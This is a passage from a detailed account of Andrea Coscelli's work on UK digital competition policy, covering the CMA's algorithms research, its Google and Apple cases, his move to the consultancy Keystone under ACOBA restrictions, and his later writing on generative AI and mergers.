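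This is a better argument than the one in the speech, and it fits his view that behavioural remedies need constant monitoring. His prediction that the next great innovation could not emerge without reform was less convincing. He relied partly on companies that had told the CMA the platforms threatened their existence, and they had an interest in saying so. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two years later, before any of the new rules applied. By June 2025, ChatGPT was receiving 10% to 20% as many UK queries as Google Search, by the CMA's count. But many of those queries were not searches in the usual sense, and Google still had over 90% of the market when the CMA excluded AI queries that did not draw on a search engine.

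In his Bannerman lecture of February 2021, Coscelli said that competition was normally better than regulation, and that the CMA had seen well-meant rules for pharmacies and legal services protect established firms and harm their customers. But he called it simplistic to think that regulation usually harms competition, and cited Open Banking as one counterexample. Earlier, at Fordham, he had cited Ofcom's requirement that BT open parts of its telephone network, which allowed rivals to offer better broadband. Both rules made established firms share something their competitors needed, but left prices to the market.

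Joseph Simons, then chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, spoke at the same session and was wary of regulation. He said that American regulators had often ended up entrenching the companies they regulated. When cable television appeared, the federal communications regulator banned it except in places that could not receive ordinary broadcasts, which protected broadcasters from the competitor most likely to challenge them.

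Coscelli accepted that regulation carried risks, but thought the problems in digital advertising were too systemic for a single intervention. That explains why he would take the risk, but not how the UK would avoid the American outcome. The proposal partly addressed this by applying its rules only to the few firms the regulator had designated, so a newcomer would not face the kind of ban that held back cable. However, the regulator would still depend on those firms for much of its information about them, and could easily come to see the market as they do.

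### The proposed regime

Coscelli credited the basic design to the Furman Review, the 2019 report by Jason Furman's panel. The review recommended a Digital Markets Unit (DMU) that would enforce a code of conduct for firms with strategic market status. The CMA adopted the idea in its advertising study and worked out how it might apply to search and social media. In December 2020, a taskforce led by the CMA gave ministers more detailed advice, including the separate merger rules.

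The DMU would first have to designate a firm by showing that it was powerful in a particular activity, and the special rules would cover only that activity. A code of conduct would then tell the firm in advance how to treat the people and businesses that depended on it. This is the main difference from ordinary competition law, under which an authority usually has to prove that a dominant firm has already broken a general prohibition. Coscelli still wanted the code to draw on existing case law. He noted, for example, that a platform that favours its own products may sometimes be helping competition.

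A code can stop a firm from abusing its power but doesn't remove that power, so the DMU would also be able to make "pro-competition interventions" to tackle its source. The DMU could fine firms that broke the rules.

Search data shows why the CMA wanted both kinds of rule. A search engine improves by recording which results people click on. Even a small search engine receives plenty of examples of common queries, but it may receive none of a rare one. Thornton and colleagues looked at the queries that each company had received only once or twice in the week they studied. Bing had received 1% of Google's rare queries, while Google had received 31.5% of Bing's. Bing therefore has less data on unusual questions and is likely to answer them worse, which makes it harder to attract the users whose searches would have supplied the missing data.

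A code of conduct would not break this circle, because Google does nothing wrong by having more users, so the CMA proposed a pro-competition intervention that would make Google share its click and query data with rival search engines. For Facebook, it proposed an intervention that would make the service work better with competing social networks, so that people could leave without losing touch with their friends.

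Sharing search data puts people's privacy at risk. They type their illnesses, addresses and names into search engines, and an unusual query is more likely than a common one to identify the person who wrote it. Unusual queries, which would help a rival search engine most, are therefore among the hardest to share safely.

### Algorithms and the DaTA unit

A regulator that wants to check how Google ranks results or sets prices needs people who can work with Google's data. The CMA had begun to hire them for its Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit, which had 35 staff by January 2021, according to the CMA's *Algorithms* (2021). Coscelli told the Fordham audience that some had doctorates in physics or applied mathematics, very different qualifications from those of the CMA's usual recruits. Others had a background in psychology and studied how website design affects people's choices.

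The unit published a research paper on algorithms that month, dividing the possible harms into those that affect consumers directly and those that weaken competition. The CMA's blog post *Algorithms* (2021), which introduced the paper, gives the example of a person who looks for a hotel room and may assume that a booking site lists the best offers first, which is a case of direct harm. A CMA investigation in 2019 found that some sites ranked hotels partly by the commission they paid, without telling customers. The companies promised to disclose this. An algorithm can also harm consumers directly by estimating how much each person is willing to pay and charging them accordingly.

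The CMA paper describes two main ways in which algorithms can weaken competition. A platform can rank its own products above those of rivals, who may be unable to tell whether they fell in the rankings for that reason or because customers liked them less. Pricing algorithms may also help firms to collude. If each firm's software instantly matches any price cut, no firm gains by cutting prices, and prices can stay high without any agreement.

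The second possibility is hard to challenge legally because the law generally requires some agreement or contact between the firms. Asked about it at Fordham, Coscelli said he first wanted to understand the facts of particular cases. He hoped existing law would be enough, and said the CMA would ask the government to fill any gap. Simons compared the problem to a 1980s American case against makers of a petrol additive, whose contract terms had made it easier to keep prices high. His agency had lost that case on appeal.

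Coscelli took a stronger position on explaining algorithms than on collusion, saying it was "not acceptable" for firms to be unable to explain their algorithms' outputs. The recipient of these explanations is not identified in the published speech, but at the conference he said "to us", which suggests he was thinking of explanations to the authority rather than to every customer.

Coscelli left open what would count as an explanation. A hotel site can list the factors in its ranking and say how much weight it gives to commission. A machine-learning system works out its own rules from large amounts of data. A company using one may know what goal it set and be able to test how the results change, but still be unable to trace why one hotel came third. Coscelli said the CMA would look at how requirements to explain and audit algorithms might work in practice. CMA staff had already found in the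 advertising study that outside testing might not be enough, because even with billions of auction records they could not tell from the results alone how Google adjusted prices for the quality of an advert.

Coscelli expected this work to become more important as firms made more use of machine learning and artificial intelligence. The algorithms behind online services are often a form of AI, according to the CMA paper. He was concerned with the algorithms' effects on consumers and competition, and was not taking a position on the wider safety of AI.

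### Cases under existing law

While it waited for new powers, the CMA opened several digital cases under its existing ones. After finding people trading fake reviews online, it secured promises from Facebook, Instagram and eBay to remove the material and stop it from reappearing. By October 2020 it was also examining whether large websites did enough to protect users from fake reviews, with DaTA staff looking for suspicious patterns. In June 2021 it opened formal investigations into Amazon and Google. In 2025, after Coscelli had left, both companies agreed to tighten their checks.

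In January 2021 the CMA began to investigate Google's Privacy Sandbox, a project to remove third-party cookies from the Chrome browser and replace some of their functions. The CMA was worried because of what it had found in its advertising study. Google had randomly blocked cookie data for some adverts in an experiment, and CMA staff estimated from the UK results that this cut publishers' revenue from those adverts by around 70%. The long-run effect would probably be smaller, because publishers without cookies in the experiment were competing with others that still had them. But Google had plenty of its own data, so it could have gained if other companies lost theirs.

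In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to remove the cookies until the CMA's competition concerns had been resolved, and not to design the replacements to favour its own advertising business. Google later dropped its plan to remove cookies, and the CMA released it from the commitments in October 2025.

The CMA opened a case on Apple's App Store in March 2021, after developers complained about its terms, including the requirement to use Apple's payment system for many purchases. It closed the case in August 2024 without deciding whether Apple had broken the law, because it expected to deal with the issue better under the new regime. The lack of a ruling after more than three years gives some support to Coscelli's claim that the old tools were too slow, although the CMA used them to secure detailed rules within about a year in the Privacy Sandbox case,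 where the company was willing to negotiate.

### What Parliament and his successors did

Ministers introduced a bill in April 2023, nine months after Coscelli left. Parliament passed it as the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in May 2024, and the digital regime began in January 2025. The Act kept the main parts of the proposal. According to Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations* (2025), the CMA can designate a firm only if it finds that the firm has "substantial and entrenched market power" and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. The code of conduct became a set of "conduct requirements" that the CMA writes for each firm. The Act kept pro-competition interventions and allows fines of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover. It also lets the CMA fine companies for breaking consumer law, a power Coscelli had asked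 for in his Bannerman lecture.

His successor, Sarah Cardell, and Will Hayter, who leads the work on digital markets, became responsible for using these powers. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covers the AI summaries that Google shows with its results and its conversational AI Mode. It excludes the Gemini assistant for now, according to The Media Leader's *Google designated with ‘strategic market status’ by UK Competition and Markets Authority*.

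The CMA began by negotiating with the mobile platforms. Apple and Google made commitments on how they review and rank apps and use developers' data, which took effect on 1 April 2026. In June the CMA proposed a formal rule that would let developers direct users to payment options outside the app stores. The rule would cap fees on those payments below the current commissions (Stanciuc, *UK regulator proposes letting developers steer users off Apple and Google payments*, 2026). The CMA had not made a final decision by early November (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Designates Google’s Mobile Platform for Five Years*, 2026). It has also proposed to designate Microsoft in business software, and must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

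The think tank IPPR has called on ministers to change the steer they give the CMA on how to use its powers. In *On track*, Hayter (2026) defended commitments as a quick way to deal with relatively simple problems, but said the CMA would not necessarily use them for harder ones.

The formal rules have gone furthest for Google's search business. Hayter counted three conduct requirements in force by September 2026, all introduced that June. Publishers can now refuse to let Google use their content in its AI search features. Google must also rank results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *UK Introduces New Rules to Ensure Fairness in Google Search* (2026). Southern (2026), in *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*, reported that this rule also covers Google's AI summaries and that Google must give notice before it makes significant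 changes to its rankings. A further rule, on giving people a choice of search engine, was still under consideration in late October.

The remaining requirement, on data, is much narrower than the CMA's 2020 proposal. It lets users transfer their own search history to authorised companies, such as rewards platforms, according to Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*. A rival search engine could collect a useful set of rare queries this way only if a great many people sent it their search history. Six years after the advertising study, Google still did not have to give its competitors general access to its click and query data.

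## Consulting and public comment after the CMA

Coscelli was already advising companies on their dealings with competition authorities when Parliament passed the digital markets law in 2024. He had joined Keystone, an American consultancy, on 3 January 2023 as a partner and co-head of its European practice. He shared the role with Cristina Caffarra, a former colleague who had set up the firm's London office the previous summer. By December 2024 the conference organiser Informa Connect was listing him as head rather than co-head of Keystone Europe. In 2026 his title in a Global Competition Review speaker biography was senior partner and head of Europe.

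### What Keystone does

Greg Richards and Marco Iansiti, a Harvard Business School professor, founded Keystone in 2003. The firm combines economics with computer science and business strategy, and its clients include technology companies, law firms and government agencies. The London office has more than 30 economists and technologists, who work with over 100 colleagues in the United States, according to Global Competition Review.

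Much of Keystone's merger work resembles what Coscelli did as a consultant before he joined Ofcom. Keystone also advises companies before they approach an authority, assessing the risk that the authority will object and suggesting how to address its concerns. Later, Keystone may help design a remedy or supply an expert witness, according to its *Merger Advisory Services*.

When Keystone announced Coscelli's appointment, Richards said the firm was expanding because the EU and the UK were becoming leading forces in antitrust and digital regulation. Coscelli had helped make that true of the UK during his six years as head of the CMA. Stricter authorities give companies more reason to pay for advice, so the policies he had supported increased demand for all competition consultancies, including Keystone, though this isn't evidence of his motives either way.

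### The conditions on his move

Coscelli needed advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before he could take the job at Keystone. The committee judged the risk low that Keystone was rewarding him for something he had done in office, as he had made no decisions specific to the firm. Keystone had done some unpaid work for the CMA, helping it find digital experts and explaining the technical side of online advertising, but a project director had arranged this without Coscelli's involvement.

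The committee was more worried about what he knew. He had seen confidential information about companies under investigation and knew which cases the CMA was planning. Keystone's past clients included Uber, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Pfizer. If a company under investigation or one of its competitors hired Keystone, his knowledge could give that client an unfair advantage. The committee said this risk was hard to control because Keystone's future clients were unknown. It also saw a risk that people would think he could influence his former colleagues.

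Coscelli replied that he was returning to his old profession and that the law already barred him from using confidential information. He said the CMA had published almost everything there was to know about its procedures. He also said his role had differed from that of the senior officials who run government departments, because the CMA's work is quasi-judicial, meaning it must decide cases on evidence and under set rules. The CMA made similar arguments and added that companies were ready to challenge its decisions in court.

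These replies address concerns about Coscelli's influence better than concerns about what he knows. A phone call from a former chief executive is unlikely to change a decision that several people make and a court can review. But he would still remember what he read at the CMA, and its published guidelines don't show which markets it plans to investigate next. The CMA accepted that he had seen highly sensitive material of this kind and proposed to keep him away from the cases concerned.

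Coscelli also said he had chosen Keystone because it had no presence in Europe, which limited the scope for conflicts with his time at the CMA. But Keystone said when it announced his appointment that it had served major technology clients in the region for the previous decade. His new job also included helping to set up offices in London and Brussels, so any protection from the firm's absence would soon disappear.

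The CMA suggested a three-month wait and a six-month ban on any matter involving Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon or Pfizer. ACOBA instead made him wait six months before starting the job, counted from 24 June 2022, when the CMA had taken him off its most sensitive digital and pharmaceutical cases. He stayed in office until 27 July, so he could start the new job just under five months after leaving. He joined Keystone ten days after the wait ended.

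Other restrictions lasted for two years from his last day in office, until late July 2024:

- He could not advise Keystone or its clients on any matter the CMA had under consideration while he was chief executive.
- He could not lobby the CMA or the rest of government, or deal with them at all on the firm's behalf.
- He could not advise the firm on bids for government contracts, or on contracts relating directly to the government's work.
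- He could not lobby outside contacts he had made in office, including foreign governments, to win business for Keystone.

A ban on using privileged information had no end date. The CMA was willing to let Coscelli contact it about entirely new cases, but the committee refused. The CMA could still contact him if it needed to.

### What the conditions could prevent

The two-year ban covered, for example, Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, because Coscelli was still chief executive when the CMA's *Microsoft / Activision Blizzard merger inquiry* (2022) began on 6 July 2022. He left office three weeks later, and the CMA had already taken him off its most sensitive digital cases. The CMA blocked the original deal in April 2023 and later approved a revised version with conditions.

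Keystone jointly advised Microsoft on the deal before the CMA and the European Commission. ACOBA's conditions allowed this because they restricted Coscelli, not the firm. Keystone had promised to put any matter involving the CMA behind an "ethical wall", with files open only to the project team. Its account of the case does not mention Coscelli, and there is no evidence that he worked on it, but outsiders cannot check how well such a wall works. The list of current and planned cases is also redacted in the published version of ACOBA's letter, so the public cannot see everything he had to avoid.

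The conditions still allowed him to use his general experience. From January 2023 he could advise a company on a new merger that the CMA might review, provided he stayed in the background. He told the committee he wanted to do this kind of work. A client might value his sense of which arguments persuade CMA officials. He would keep that knowledge through any waiting period, though it would become less useful as staff and policies changed.

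*Spamming the regulator*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that economic consultancies help large technology companies by producing supposedly neutral reports, and criticises the "regular revolving door" between these firms and the European Commission's competition department. It concerns Brussels, but the same question arises in London. The usual defence is that authorities need people who understand how companies argue their cases, and that fewer of them would join if they could not return to consulting afterwards. Both arguments apply to Coscelli, whose consulting experience helped to qualify him for the CMA, where his work then made him more valuable to a consultancy.

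### The growth agenda

Coscelli's best-documented public comments since leaving the CMA concern the government's attempt to make it friendlier to business. In October 2024 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, told international investors that he would "rip out" bureaucracy that blocked investment and make regulators take growth seriously. That December, ministers wrote to regulators asking for ideas to support growth, and the CMA's reply disappointed them. On 21 January 2025 they replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, initially on an interim basis. They wanted to send a signal while the chancellor and business secretary were seeking investment in Davos, according to the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair*.

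Coscelli discussed these events in April 2025 on *The CMA Adopts a Growth Agenda*, an episode of the podcast Rethinking Antitrust. Eben and Reader (2025) report several of his remarks in *United Kingdom*, an article on the CMA's change of direction. He thought that dismissing a chair who came from business and understood growth and productivity did not look like the smartest move "from a PR point of view". He believed the choice of a former Amazon executive was meant to show investors that the CMA would now be good for growth.

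He also recalled that early in his tenure, senior Conservative ministers had clearly told him to be "more interventionist" to help the average consumer. He believed this came from how they interpreted the Brexit vote. His account adds a possible explanation to the dispute over why the CMA became stricter, one he did not give in his 2020 speech. It is one participant's memory of private conversations several years earlier, so it cannot show how much difference the ministers' encouragement made. But it suggests that political pressure on the CMA began before 2025, and that Coscelli agreed with the direction of the earlier pressure.

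Coscelli acknowledged on the podcast that businesses, particularly large investors, had complained during his tenure that the threat of CMA action was a reason not to invest in Britain. Eben and Reader point out that companies have strong motives to exaggerate such complaints, and consider the CMA's reputation for overreach largely undeserved. Bokkerink has argued that tax, energy prices and planning laws matter more to investors. John Fingleton, who founded the Association of Competition Economics with Coscelli, thought no British regulator was more pro-growth than the CMA. He suggested that ministers picked on it because it was the only one international investors had heard of.

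Gurr became permanent chair in February 2026, for a five-year term. MPs on the Business and Trade Committee approved the appointment but raised his past at Amazon as a possible conflict of interest. Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* reports that he then withdrew from any decision on whether to investigate Amazon under the digital markets regime. ACOBA had considered the same concern in Coscelli's case, except that Gurr had moved from industry to the regulator. The law firm also reports that the CMA had planned to expand the Digital Markets Unit to 200 people, but that the unit's staff had fallen by 16% to 62 since the regime began.

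The government has also been planning to abolish the independent panel that decides Phase 2 mergers, according to Macfarlanes' *The likely implications for UK competition policy of Andy Burnham’s premiership*, written as Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026. Ministers wanted the CMA to be more accountable to government. The change would weaken one of the CMA's arguments for letting Coscelli join Keystone, which was that the CMA's chief executive had no say in Phase 2 decisions. A future chief executive with more control over merger cases might reasonably face a longer wait before taking such a job.

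### Generative AI and mergers

Coscelli has published little under his own name about AI and competition since leaving office. In September 2023 his firm, Keystone, responded to a CMA report on foundation models, the large AI models that other companies adapt for their own products. *Laying the foundations for competition in AI* argued that the CMA should have said more about feedback loops, in which an AI product improves as more people use it and the market may then tip towards one dominant firm. It suggested access to data as a possible remedy, much like the CMA's earlier proposal for Google's search data. The post has no named author, so it cannot be taken as Coscelli's own view.

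His main signed piece is *Generative AI and Competitive Disruption*, an April 2026 article with Chissell and colleagues about industries outside the technology sector. It begins with a fall in share prices after the AI company Anthropic released a new model and tools for marketing, legal and finance work. Within a week, Thomson Reuters lost 20% of its value and the London Stock Exchange Group lost 12%. Investors apparently expected AI to take business from these companies. Coscelli and his co-authors ask how a competition authority should allow for this when one of these companies wants to merge.

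AI's effect on competition depends on which costs it reduces and for whom. If it makes accounting and administration cheaper, a company can be profitable at a smaller size. More firms can then enter the market, and a merger between two existing firms matters less. This holds only if newcomers can use AI as effectively as established firms. If the savings depend on data that only the market leaders own, AI strengthens the leaders. They might also use lower production costs to cut prices for long enough to keep newcomers out.

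Cheaper research can lead firms to spend more on it. The article draws on the economist John Sutton, who studied industries in which firms choose how much to spend on improving their products and cannot recover the money if they leave. Suppose AI halves the cost of testing a new design. If customers strongly prefer the best product, each firm may test so many more designs that total research spending rises. A newcomer then has to spend more than before to catch up. A merger in such a market could make it even harder for others to grow, or it could let two smaller firms afford the research needed to challenge the leader. Spending rises more slowly if extra research stops producing much improvement.

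Coscelli and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that AI is bringing new competition, including share price movements, investment in start-ups and customers' willingness to switch to AI products. Share prices are the weakest of these on their own. A fall can show that investors expect lower profits, but not whether new competition would replace the competition a particular merger removes. Coscelli and colleagues also note that merger reviews usually look only two or three years ahead, and AI may take longer than that to change an industry.

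In 2020 Coscelli argued that an uncertain future was no excuse for leaving a merger alone. The 2026 article is consistent with this, since it still asks authorities to look beyond today's market shares. But at the CMA he worried about future competitors that a merger might eliminate, while the article explains how merging companies could show that future competitors will make their deal less harmful. It advises them to provide detailed evidence about their industry within a sound economic framework, which is a service Keystone sells. His commercial interest is a reason to check how well the analysis fits a particular merger, though it does not make the analysis wrong. The subject was new for the CMA. By the article's count, outside deals and partnerships between technology companies, only one CMA merger assessment had mentioned uses of generative AI, and only briefly, in the case of the picture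 agencies Getty Images and Shutterstock.
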